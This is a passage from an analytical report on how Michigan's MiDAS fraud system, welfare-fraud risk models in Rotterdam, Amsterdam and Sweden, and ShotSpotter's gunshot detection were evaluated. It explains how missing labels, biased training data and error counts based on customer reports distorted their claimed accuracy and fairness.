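The agency eventually counted 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and 4,955 that had been resolved on appeal. An evaluator who treated every unappealed finding as correct and every appealed one as wrong would have calculated an error rate of about 7%.

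### What the re-examinations found

The agency carried out the first review with the US Department of Labor in 2016. It covered 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, out of 53,633 it had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, turned out not to be fraud.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May it had reviewed 14,454 of them, upholding 7,582 and overturning 6,872, a reversal rate of 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, staff reached the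 claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency already had the relevant information but had received it after the original decision. In 5%, there had been no overpayment.

In August, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published final figures for all 62,784 unappealed findings in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. If the 22,427 cases from the first review are among those 40,195, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the others, so the well-known 93% reversal rate from that first review does not apply to automated findings in general.

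The agency upheld 30% of the findings it had treated as settled in its records. If the review's answers are correct, the unrecorded error share in the formula for recorded precision was about 90% or more.

The review's findings are institutional labels too. Missing information counted against claimants in the original process, but often counted in their favour in the review. Staff reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. Some people cleared this way may have worked while claiming benefits. The reversal rate is therefore the share of findings that the agency could not support, which is not quite the same as the share of claimants who were honest. The review could also leave a wrong fraud finding in place. Michelle Davison won a late appeal in May 2017, after the agency had already reviewed her case.

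The agency reversed 44% of the findings that involved an investigator, compared with 85% of those that did not. The gap does not reliably measure what the investigators added, because the cases referred to them may have differed from the rest. Staff could also decide cases using the same logic trees as the software, in which case they might catch a mistake in applying the rules but would repeat any mistake in the rules themselves. Their involvement was sometimes slight. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his answers to a two-year-old questionnaire and opened the file. About four hours later, MiDAS moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed".

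The administrative law judges who heard appeals provided the closest thing to independent labels, since they did not work for the agency and could hear evidence from claimants. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the state auditor's finding that judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them. The other 92% includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, as well as outright reversals, though some accounts, including Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), present the whole figure as an error rate. The 8% may also understate how often the agency's fraud findings were right, because people with a good defence had more reason to appeal. Judges affirmed only 21% of the agency's decisions in cases that did not involve fraud, so the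 low figure may partly reflect how appeals went in general.

### Reconciling the totals

Published accounts disagree about how many people Michigan falsely accused, mostly because they count cases as people or use different stages of the review.

- Associated Press (2017) reported at least 20,000 people. This matches the 20,965 findings that the first review judged wrong.
- Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives more than 34,000 people, which matches 85% of the 40,195 automated findings.
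- Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives about 40,000 people, as does Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*. In early 2017 that was roughly the number of people whose cases were under review, including people whose findings the agency went on to uphold.
- WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) treats the final number of reversed cases as a number of people.

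The final number of overturned cases was 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Kohl applies the 93% error rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would imply over 55,000 errors.

The state did not announce how many people it had cleared, but its figures give a range. MIRS reports that the 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people. The agency upheld 18,856 cases and reversed the other 43,928, which means at most 43,928 people had a finding reversed. At most 18,856 people had no finding reversed, so at least 31,054 people had one reversed.

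### How the correction came about

The agency had early warnings. In April 2014 a judge blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS, and the agency's representative conceded that the claimant had not committed fraud. The District Court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and senior official at the agency, that he had advised against the logic trees for finding fraud and that his advice was not followed. Another official testified that he and Geskey had looked into whether the agency was treating every overpayment as fraud and concluded that it was not.

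The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Existing accusations remained in effect. The next month, the Department of Labor told her that federal rules required a full investigation before any fraud finding. She replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit on automation. The department formally found a violation that November.

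The agency re-examined the cases itself, but much of the pressure to do so came from outside. Claimants' lawyers had sued in state and federal court in 2015. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pushed for a review, and when the 93% figure came out in December 2016 he demanded that the state check the remaining cases. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that he also wanted an audit of the penalty and interest fund, which had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. The state then promised a full review. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed each finding.

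The state's main explanation was that most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. It added that appeals often bring out facts the agency had not been given. According to Carr, the agency was under pressure before it adopted MiDAS because it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and the state auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. These are fair reasons to look harder for overpayments, but they do not justify recording an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

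### The settlement and the current rules

Wanda Stokes, the official in charge of the 2017 review, apologized publicly, and the state said it was refunding $20.8 million. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement of that case, covering about 3,000 people. In the federal lawsuit over Cahoo's and others' cases, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in an opinion by Sutton (2023). It did so because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law, and its ruling did not depend on how often MiDAS was right.

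Michigan law now requires a person to verify any fraud finding, and the state has cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. The agency kept using MiDAS to flag cases. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* reports that as late as March 2020, a claimant who had made a mistake could face a fraud accusation for choosing "I needed the money" from a list of explanations. In April 2023 the state signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte for a replacement, which the agency hoped to have running by 2025.

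The agency stopped making automatic decisions but kept the rule that had hidden the original errors. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treats a finding as final if nobody appeals within 30 days, even when the person never received it. In March 2020, the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had accused, roughly the number of findings the agency upheld when it reviewed its own work.

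## Welfare fraud scores in Sweden, Amsterdam and Rotterdam

When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its fraud findings, it reopened only cases in which it had accused someone, so the review could uncover false accusations but not missed fraud. European welfare agencies that use machine learning to choose whom to investigate have the same gap in their records. The gap matters more for them because they also train their models on those records.

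Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, each built a model that scored people who claimed benefits. A high score led to an investigation, and the investigators' findings became labels. Försäkringskassan also investigated about a thousand randomly chosen parents, which later let outsiders test its model much more thoroughly than the other two.

### Why uninvestigated people have no label

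*The Selective Labels Problem*, the bail paper that named this gap, also proposed a method called contraction for comparing an algorithm with judges. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss their court date. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 of 100, and 11 miss theirs. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all on record, and removes the ten it rates riskiest. If eight of those ten are among the 15 who missed court, the algorithm would have released 80 people with seven missed court dates, compared with the stricter judge's 11.

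*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the bail simulation described above, applied the same idea to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge a defendant got depended mostly on who was working that day. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Following the algorithm's ranking would have achieved the same reduction while jailing only 6.3 points more.

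That comparison only adds people to the jailed group. To estimate what would happen if courts released people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants who had been released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

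A benefit agency has no fraud label for people it doesn't investigate, just as bail data has no label for defendants the judge jails. The agency can calculate its model's precision, if its investigators' findings are sound, but not its recall or false positive rate. It also can't tell whether a different model would do better. Suppose a new model would pick 1,000 people, of whom the agency has already investigated 600 and found errors in 300. The other 400 have no label, so the new model's precision could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

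Standard statistical corrections for non-random samples assume that every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption fails when experts consistently decide certain cases the same way. It also fails when an agency investigates only the people with the highest scores.

Past suspicion can also distort what a model learns. Suppose that 20% of the women and 20% of the men on welfare have made an error. The agency investigates 100 women after tips from people who know them, and finds that 60 of them made errors. It also investigates 100 men because they live in a certain neighbourhood, and finds that 20 of them made errors. A model trained on these 200 investigations will learn that women are three times as likely to make errors, even if the investigators treated everybody fairly.

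If the agency then acts on the scores and retrains the model, it will investigate more women and may discover that it overestimated their risk. It is much less likely to discover that it underestimated a group's risk, because it stops investigating people with low scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies this problem for insurers. Its simulations suggest that if an insurer always checks the claims with the highest scores, the model can fail to learn the true pattern of fraud. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores. An investigator would then be 20 times as likely to pick a claim with a predicted fraud risk of 40% as one with a risk of 2%, but would still check some low-risk claims. Ignoring the scores would also give the model good data, but would catch less fraud in the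 meantime.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, that turned 315 pieces of information about a person into a score between 0 and 1. The city selected the people with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000 a year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and the data behind it.

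Rotterdam trained the model on people it had already investigated, labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". A "yes" covered any breach of the rules, deliberate or accidental. The city explained that the law requires recipients to report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to discover changes early, before people received too much or too little for a long time. For that purpose, an accidental failure to report matters as much as a deliberate one. But a model trained on this label predicts incorrect payments, so a high score is not evidence of dishonesty.

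About half of the people in the training data had the "yes" label, compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random. The data combined random checks with cases chosen by earlier versions of the model, anonymous tips, and "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Even so, age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

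Internal tests showed that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If the baseline was the 21% rate in the random sample, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule, deliberately or by accident, and the other two-thirds had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The 50% figure suggests the model was better than that, but still not strong.

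The city defends the model in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. According to the entry, the model only chose whom to invite for an interview. A member of staff then investigated each person in the same way, however they had been selected, and decided whether the benefit was lawful. This is a safeguard against automatic findings like Michigan's, but it does not supply labels for people the city never invited. The entry also states that the algorithm did not process age, which contradicts the city's own evaluation of the model it used in 2020 and 2021.

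Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, and the register gives February 2022 as its end date. The city had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias it found. It later gave up on a replacement because it could not rule out using information related to nationality or origin, such as language skills.

### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used only 15 inputs, none of them gender or ethnic background, and let staff see how each input affected the score. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated.

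Amsterdam's model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy". This label recorded a caseworker's opinion that someone should look into the application further, so it was a less direct measure of fraud than Rotterdam's label. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than 50% of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

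That difference affects what a score means. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. If the scores were accurate for data in which half the cases were positive, and the true share among new applicants was 7%, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being investigation worthy. (The odds of 0.56 to 0.44 are multiplied by 7/93.) This estimate is rough because the 7% is based on caseworkers' suspicions.

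The city put a lot of work into testing for bias. These are its results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the second. The figures also imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labeled investigation-worthy. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, that would explain part of the gap, and none of these measures could detect it.

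Amsterdam chose to equalize the third row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical because it doesn't require labels for people the model did not flag.

In the pre-pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. When caseworkers selected applications themselves, they were more likely to investigate women wrongly than men, but apparently less likely to investigate non-Dutch applicants wrongly than Dutch ones.

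The city then reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the other cases it did the opposite. This removed nearly all the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

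In a pilot from June to August 2023, the model screened every incoming application. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also failed at its main task, because it mostly increased the number of investigations and barely improved the chance that an investigation was worthwhile. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

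Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. It found the reversal harder to explain. Correcting for nationality in old cases did not guarantee that the correction would suit new ones. The city also had no comparison group during the pilot, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. Some detailed figures are uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself, and it could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

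Caseworkers supplied the labels at every stage. Amsterdam had a more open process than most agencies and was willing to stop when the results were poor, but its tests measured whether the model's flags matched its staff's judgments about who looked suspicious.

### Sweden's random sample

Sweden pays parents just under 80% of their income when they stay home to look after a sick child. Until the end of 2012, parents needed a certificate from the child's preschool or school. After that, the agency relied on checks with employers and childcare providers, and in 2014 it began using a risk model to choose many of those checks.

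*Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* ("Incorrect payments of temporary parental benefit"), a 2018 study by Arnek and Lovén, two of the agency's own analysts, reports that the agency checked 93,150 applications in 2013, all chosen at random. In 2017 it checked 19,590, of which only 1,065 were chosen at random. It kept the random checks so that it could estimate how common errors were and adjust the model.

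The agency's best defence comes from its random checks, which show that the model was clearly better than chance at finding errors. In 2017 the agency found errors for 64% of the people the model selected, compared with about a third of the randomly selected applications. Checks chosen by the model also prevented roughly three times as much incorrect spending per application as random checks. The first comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the 64% is a share of people, some of whom had several applications checked, while the random figure is a share of applications.

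However, the definition of an error had changed. Random checks found errors in 7% of applications in 2013 and 35% in 2015. Arnek and Lovén attribute most of the increase to a change in 2015, when staff began recording every error, no matter how small.

The agency's independent inspectorate, the ISF, examined the model in a 2018 report, using data on 6,129 parents the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 had been chosen at random. For each group, the ISF compared the group's share of the errors in the random sample with its share of the errors the model found, which amounts to comparing the model's recall across groups. The ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this conclusion and said it was unclear whether the ISF's tests were accepted ways of measuring equal treatment.

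Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the same data from the ISF. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains how the reporters used the random sample to estimate false positive rates, which cannot be calculated from the model's selections alone. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, which implies about 429,600 men among the 977,730 people whom the reporters assumed the model had scored. Multiplying that number by the share of randomly chosen men with no error gives the number of men who had done nothing wrong, which is the denominator of the false positive rate for men. Arnek and Lovén give a lower total of 904,248 applicants in 2017, but the difference does not affect the ratio of one group's rate to another's, because the total cancels out.

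The table shows how many times higher each rate was for the first group than for the second.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people with no error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

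The random sample showed that women made no more errors than men, yet the model selected women more than one and a half times as often as men. Its selections of women were also wrong more often, so the gap in wrong flags was wider than the gap in selections.

The other three groups are harder to judge because, as in the COMPAS dispute, precision and the false positive rate lead to opposite conclusions about who was treated worse, whereas both were unfavourable for women. The model flagged innocent people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as innocent people with a Swedish background, but its flags were also more likely to be right for those with a foreign background. An agency that cares mainly about precision could say that the model, if anything, flagged people with a Swedish background too readily.

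The agency's own staff produced the labels behind these results. They could not check whether self-employed parents had really stayed off work, and private preschools did not have to tell them whether a child had been absent. However, an independent experiment supports the finding about women. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), based on a randomized trial in spring 2006, estimated that excess use made up 19% of women's total use of the benefit and 28% of men's. That trial was more than a decade older and measured something slightly different, but its results do not support a model that gives women higher risk scores.

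The data cover only one year, and each characteristic came in a separate file, so nobody could examine combinations such as women with a foreign background. The agency also withheld the model's code and inputs, so the cause of the disparities is unknown.

### Two wrong days

The Swedish labels recorded whether an application contained an error, not whether the parent had meant to cheat. Under Swedish law, benefit crime requires intent or gross negligence. In 2018 Arnek and Lovén reviewed 1,013 of the randomly chosen applications from 2017 and found that 269 would have led to incorrect payments. They wrote that they could not tell how many of the errors were deliberate. Caseworkers told them that misunderstood rules and badly completed forms were fairly common.

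A year later the agency classified the same cases by intent. According to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), 257 faulty cases remained after employers and childcare providers supplied new evidence in some of the others. One employee in the department that runs the benefit judged each case and discussed the difficult ones with colleagues. The agency classed 154 cases, about 60%, as "suspected intentional".

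Staff based this judgement partly on whether the parent got in touch after the agency told them about an error. If the parent did, staff treated the error as an ordinary mistake, and if not, as suspected intentional. Michigan's software had likewise treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. The Swedish practice had milder consequences, because it produced a statistic rather than a penalty, and Swedish staff also accepted other signs of an honest mistake, such as later applications without errors. But a parent might stay silent because they accepted the correction, or because the sum was too small to argue about; in 38 of the 257 cases, the error amounted to only minutes.

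For the agency's later fraud estimates, caseworkers again checked a random sample of applications and found at least one incorrectly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then used a simpler rule, counting every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had investigated whether the parents meant to cheat. When Lighthouse Reports changed the cutoff to four days, most of the estimated fraud disappeared.

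| Rule for calling an error intentional | Share of faulty applications |
|---|---|
| Staff judgement, with silence counted as a sign of intent | about 60% |
| Two or more wrong days | nearly 25% |
| Four or more wrong days | just over 6% |

The first row comes from the 2017 sample and the other two from the later estimate, so the differences may not be due entirely to the rules. But the last two rows use the same applications, and changing the cutoff reduces the estimate from about five in 100 applications to just over one. Neither cutoff measures intent, because a parent who misunderstands the form may get a whole week wrong, while a careful cheat may claim one day at a time. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, saying the answer would help people commit fraud.

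The choice had consequences outside the agency. Försäkringskassan estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year under this benefit, including 800 million kronor lost to intentional fraud. Newspapers and the agency's annual reports repeated these estimates, which also helped justify new powers, the fraud models and the secrecy around them. The total is better supported than the fraud figure. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) puts wrong payments in 2021 at 1,394 million kronor, or 13.8% of spending on the benefit. The agency's own mistakes accounted for only 0.2 percentage points of this.

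In 2022 the agency's investigators examined 5,520 cases of suspected fraud involving this benefit and referred 1,686 of them (30.5%) to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, and about 24% of these were convictions (166) or plea bargains (83). The two years do not cover the same cases, but if both proportions held for one group, about 7% of suspected fraud cases would end in a conviction or plea bargain.

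Some of the other 93% may also have committed fraud, since prosecutors need strong evidence and may drop small cases that involve real fraud. Court outcomes therefore probably undercount fraud, while the two-day rule could overcount it. The advantage of court outcomes is that somebody outside the agency considered whether the parent was to blame.

The model's score also influenced which errors the agency treated as possible crimes. Caseworkers originally decided whether an error looked deliberate enough to send to the fraud investigators. Arnek and Lovén report that from late 2016, an application with a high risk score went to the investigators automatically if it contained any error and the parent had already used a certain amount of the benefit. Other faulty applications led only to checks on the parent's later claims. The agency made the change to control the investigators' workload. Under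 this rule, two parents who made the same mistake could be treated differently because of their scores, and the agency would find more suspected fraud among people the model rated as risky.

### How the model passed the agency's fairness test

After the ISF's criticism, the agency designed its own test of equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of the test and ran it on the 2017 data.

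In the first step, the agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency stops there and makes no adjustment.

These limits are very wide. Women made up about 56% of the random sample, so their share could never double. Men's share could fall from 44% to just over 22% before the model failed the test, so it could select about three and a half times as many women as men and still pass. The model actually selected women at a little over 1.5 times the rate of men, which raises women's share only to about 66%.

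A group that fails the first step goes on to the second, which compares its share of everyone the model selected with its share of the people the model selected correctly. A gap of more than 10 percentage points is a failure. This is a weak test of precision. Suppose women are 66% of the people selected, and the model is right about 40% of the women and 60% of the men. Of every 100 people selected, about 26 women and 20 men have made an error, so women are 56% of the correct selections. The gap is just under 10 points, and the model passes. If a group makes up less than 10% of the people selected, the model passes even if every selection in that group is wrong, because the gap can't reach 10 points.

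If a group fails both steps, a unit in the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway. In the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second step, so the agency would have approved the model its inspectorate had criticized.

The random sample showed how often each group made errors, so it could have supported a stronger test. But the agency's procedure used the sample only to count the people in each group.

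### The agency's replies and the end of the model

The agency did not dispute the reporters' findings or methods. It argued that its models were more accurate than random selection, which the 2017 figures support, and that banks, insurers and shops also use risk-based checks. It refused to disclose more, saying cheats could use the information. That concern is reasonable for the model's inputs, but it is harder to see how parents could exploit a table of error rates for men and women.

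The agency's main reply was that a wrong selection did not put anyone at a disadvantage, because a person always made the final decision. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the fraud algorithm, repeated this argument to Lighthouse Reports (2024). Human review may well prevent a wrongful refusal, but the reporters found that payments were delayed during investigations and that some parents had been left without money for essentials. The agency confirmed that it used an equal treatment test but would not release any results, and it did not explain why it needed the test if being investigated was no disadvantage. Its own data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in 2020.

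Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025, after the reporters' investigation. The social insurance agency stopped using the model while the inspection was still under way, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The data protection authority closed the case that November because any risks had ended, and it did not announce a finding on whether the model had discriminated. Riksrevisionen (2026), the national audit office, examined seven bodies, including the social insurance agency, and concluded that the state's efforts to prevent ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals were not effective. It found that the main weakness was in identifying risks beforehand.

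The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the European Union's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring it back. It now receives absence data directly from employers and expects to use them to identify errors fairly accurately. Such data can show that a parent was at work on a day they claimed for, but somebody still has to find out whether the parent meant to cheat.

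## ShotSpotter and accuracy counted from customers' error reports

In Michigan, a fraud accusation counted as correct if nobody appealed it within 30 days. The company behind ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police, uses a similar rule, counting an alert as correct unless the police department that received it reports a mistake. On this basis, the company advertises 97% accuracy. New York City auditors looked at what officers found when they arrived, and only 8% to 20% of alerts led to a confirmed shooting. Both figures can be true because nobody establishes what made the noise behind most alerts.

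The company that makes ShotSpotter was also called ShotSpotter until April 2023, when it became SoundThinking. According to SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology*, more than 180 American agencies have used its technology.

### From microphone to police response

Sensors around a neighbourhood pick up loud, sudden noises. A noise reaches nearer sensors first, so software can calculate where it came from by comparing the arrival times and directions. An algorithm discards noises that are clearly not gunfire and sends the rest to a review centre. An employee there listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either publishes an alert or dismisses the noise. The company aims to finish all this within 60 seconds.

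The reviewers have a lot of discretion. NCJA, an American criminal justice association, summarized an Associated Press report on the company's confidential operating instructions. Reviewers overrule the algorithm about 10% of the time, and the company instructs them to consider, among other things, whether the sound pattern resembles "a sideways Christmas tree". Robert Maher, a specialist in gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, said that some recordings are obvious but that with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". The company replied that human review makes the system more accurate. It also says that reviewers must identify gunfire with 99% accuracy to complete their training.

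Police treat an alert as an emergency. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how an analyst passed the alert to the city's emergency centre, which sent officers with the same priority as for gun crimes in progress. The officers looked for victims, witnesses and shell casings, then reported an outcome code. Between January 2020 and May 2021 they responded to 50,176 alerts. They recorded stopping 1,740 people after 1,056 of these alerts, and recovered at least one gun after 152.

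### How the company arrives at 97%

ShotSpotter commissioned the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics to check its figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 146,804 alerts in 2019, 233,966 in 2020 and 291,726 in 2021. Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.69% over the three years and found that customers had reported 0.36% of alerts as false.

Edgeworth used the company's own data: the number of alerts, the errors customers had reported, the company's conclusions about those errors, and samples of the monthly scorecards it sends to customers. When a customer reports an error, the company reviews the incident and either rejects the report or concludes that it sent a false alert, missed a shooting, dismissed one as something else, or placed the gunfire more than 25 metres from the true location. A false alert therefore lowers the score only if a customer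 reports it and the company agrees.

The 97.69% counts all these kinds of error, and false alerts are only about a sixth of them. The 0.36% is a better starting point for judging whether an alert is likely to be right. The company calls it a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless noises that trigger an alert. The 0.36% is the share of alerts recorded as false, so recorded precision is 99.64%.

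Recorded precision, a = p + c(1 − p), depends on both the true precision p and the share of errors that go unrecorded, c, so this figure establishes little about how often alerts are wrong. If half of all alerts were wrong, customers would have reported between three and four of the 500 wrong alerts in every 1,000, and c would be about 99.3%. If one alert in ten were wrong, c would be 96.4%.

Ordinary police work could produce such a high c. An officer who reaches an empty street and finds nothing cannot tell whether the noise was a firework or a gun, and so has no error to report. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a rebuttal to a group that campaigns against the system, acknowledges that police agencies normally notify the company of errors "rather than confirm ShotSpotter alerts".

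Edgeworth tested whether customers' reporting habits distorted the result. It ranked customers by how often they reported possible errors and removed those at or below the 5th percentile, then those at or below the 10th. In separate tests, it kept these customers but assumed that they had reported as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile, and that every extra report was a real error. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time.

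This rules out the possibility that a few customers who reported unusually few errors were raising the average, but it can't detect underreporting by nearly all customers. If half of all alerts were wrong and most customers reported about one wrong alert in a hundred, bringing the quietest customers closer to the rest would hardly change the score. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, argue that customers' error reports cannot replace proper testing, especially for software that sends armed officers to a scene and supplies evidence to courts.

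### What officers found at the scene

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* used police records of what happened after each alert. The share of alerts that led to a confirmed shooting was 20% in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in each month from January to June 2023. The auditors chose these months rather than drawing them at random, and they warn against projecting the results onto other periods. Gizmodo's *The NYPD’s Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* reports a similar result from a public defenders' organisation, which analysed more than 75,000 alerts from a nine-year period and found that the police had confirmed 16.57% of them.

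In June 2023, New York's officers responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings (13%) and classed 47 alerts (5%) as unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed, meaning officers found no evidence either way. The auditors estimated that officers spent 426.9 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts that month.

The 5% is about 14 times the rate of false alerts in Edgeworth's study. The two figures cover different periods, and New York may not be typical, but the gap suggests that customers' reports to the company leave out many false alerts, including some that officers could identify.

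Chicago's figures are lower than New York's, but they measure something different. The Inspector General counted 4,556 alerts after which officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all 50,176 alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Some of these crimes were illegal possession, so an alert set off by a firework would count if the responding officer found someone carrying an unlicensed gun. Matthews and colleagues describe the remaining 45,620 alerts as cases in which police found no evidence of a gun crime, but 8,346 of those had no recorded outcome.

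### Gunfire that leaves no evidence

The company and the police object to using confirmed shootings as a measure of accuracy. SoundThinking (2024) gave its reasons in a letter to New York's comptroller. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, and casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay there. Some people pick up casings because investigators can trace them. Most shots hit nobody, wounded people may leave, and witnesses may refuse to talk. Many alerts arrive at night, when officers can't get access to private cameras. The New York police added that detectives sometimes confirm a shooting later, and that the records the auditors used contain only the first finding at the scene. The department does not track these later confirmations, so nobody knows how many there are.

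These are good reasons not to count an unconfirmed alert as either false or correct, but the company counts it as correct when calculating its 97% accuracy figure.

The company also argues that most gunfire goes unreported, so the lack of a 911 call means little. It cites police estimates that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York are never called in. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, which found that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call. But the Brookings study used ShotSpotter's data to count the gunfire. If half of those alerts had not been gunfire, and residents had called only about real shots, the true share would have been about 25%. When critics raised this problem, SoundThinking replied that virtually every alert is a gunshot and cited its 97% accuracy rate. That rate depends on counting alerts as correct when customers report no error,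 so it cannot show whether those alerts were gunfire.

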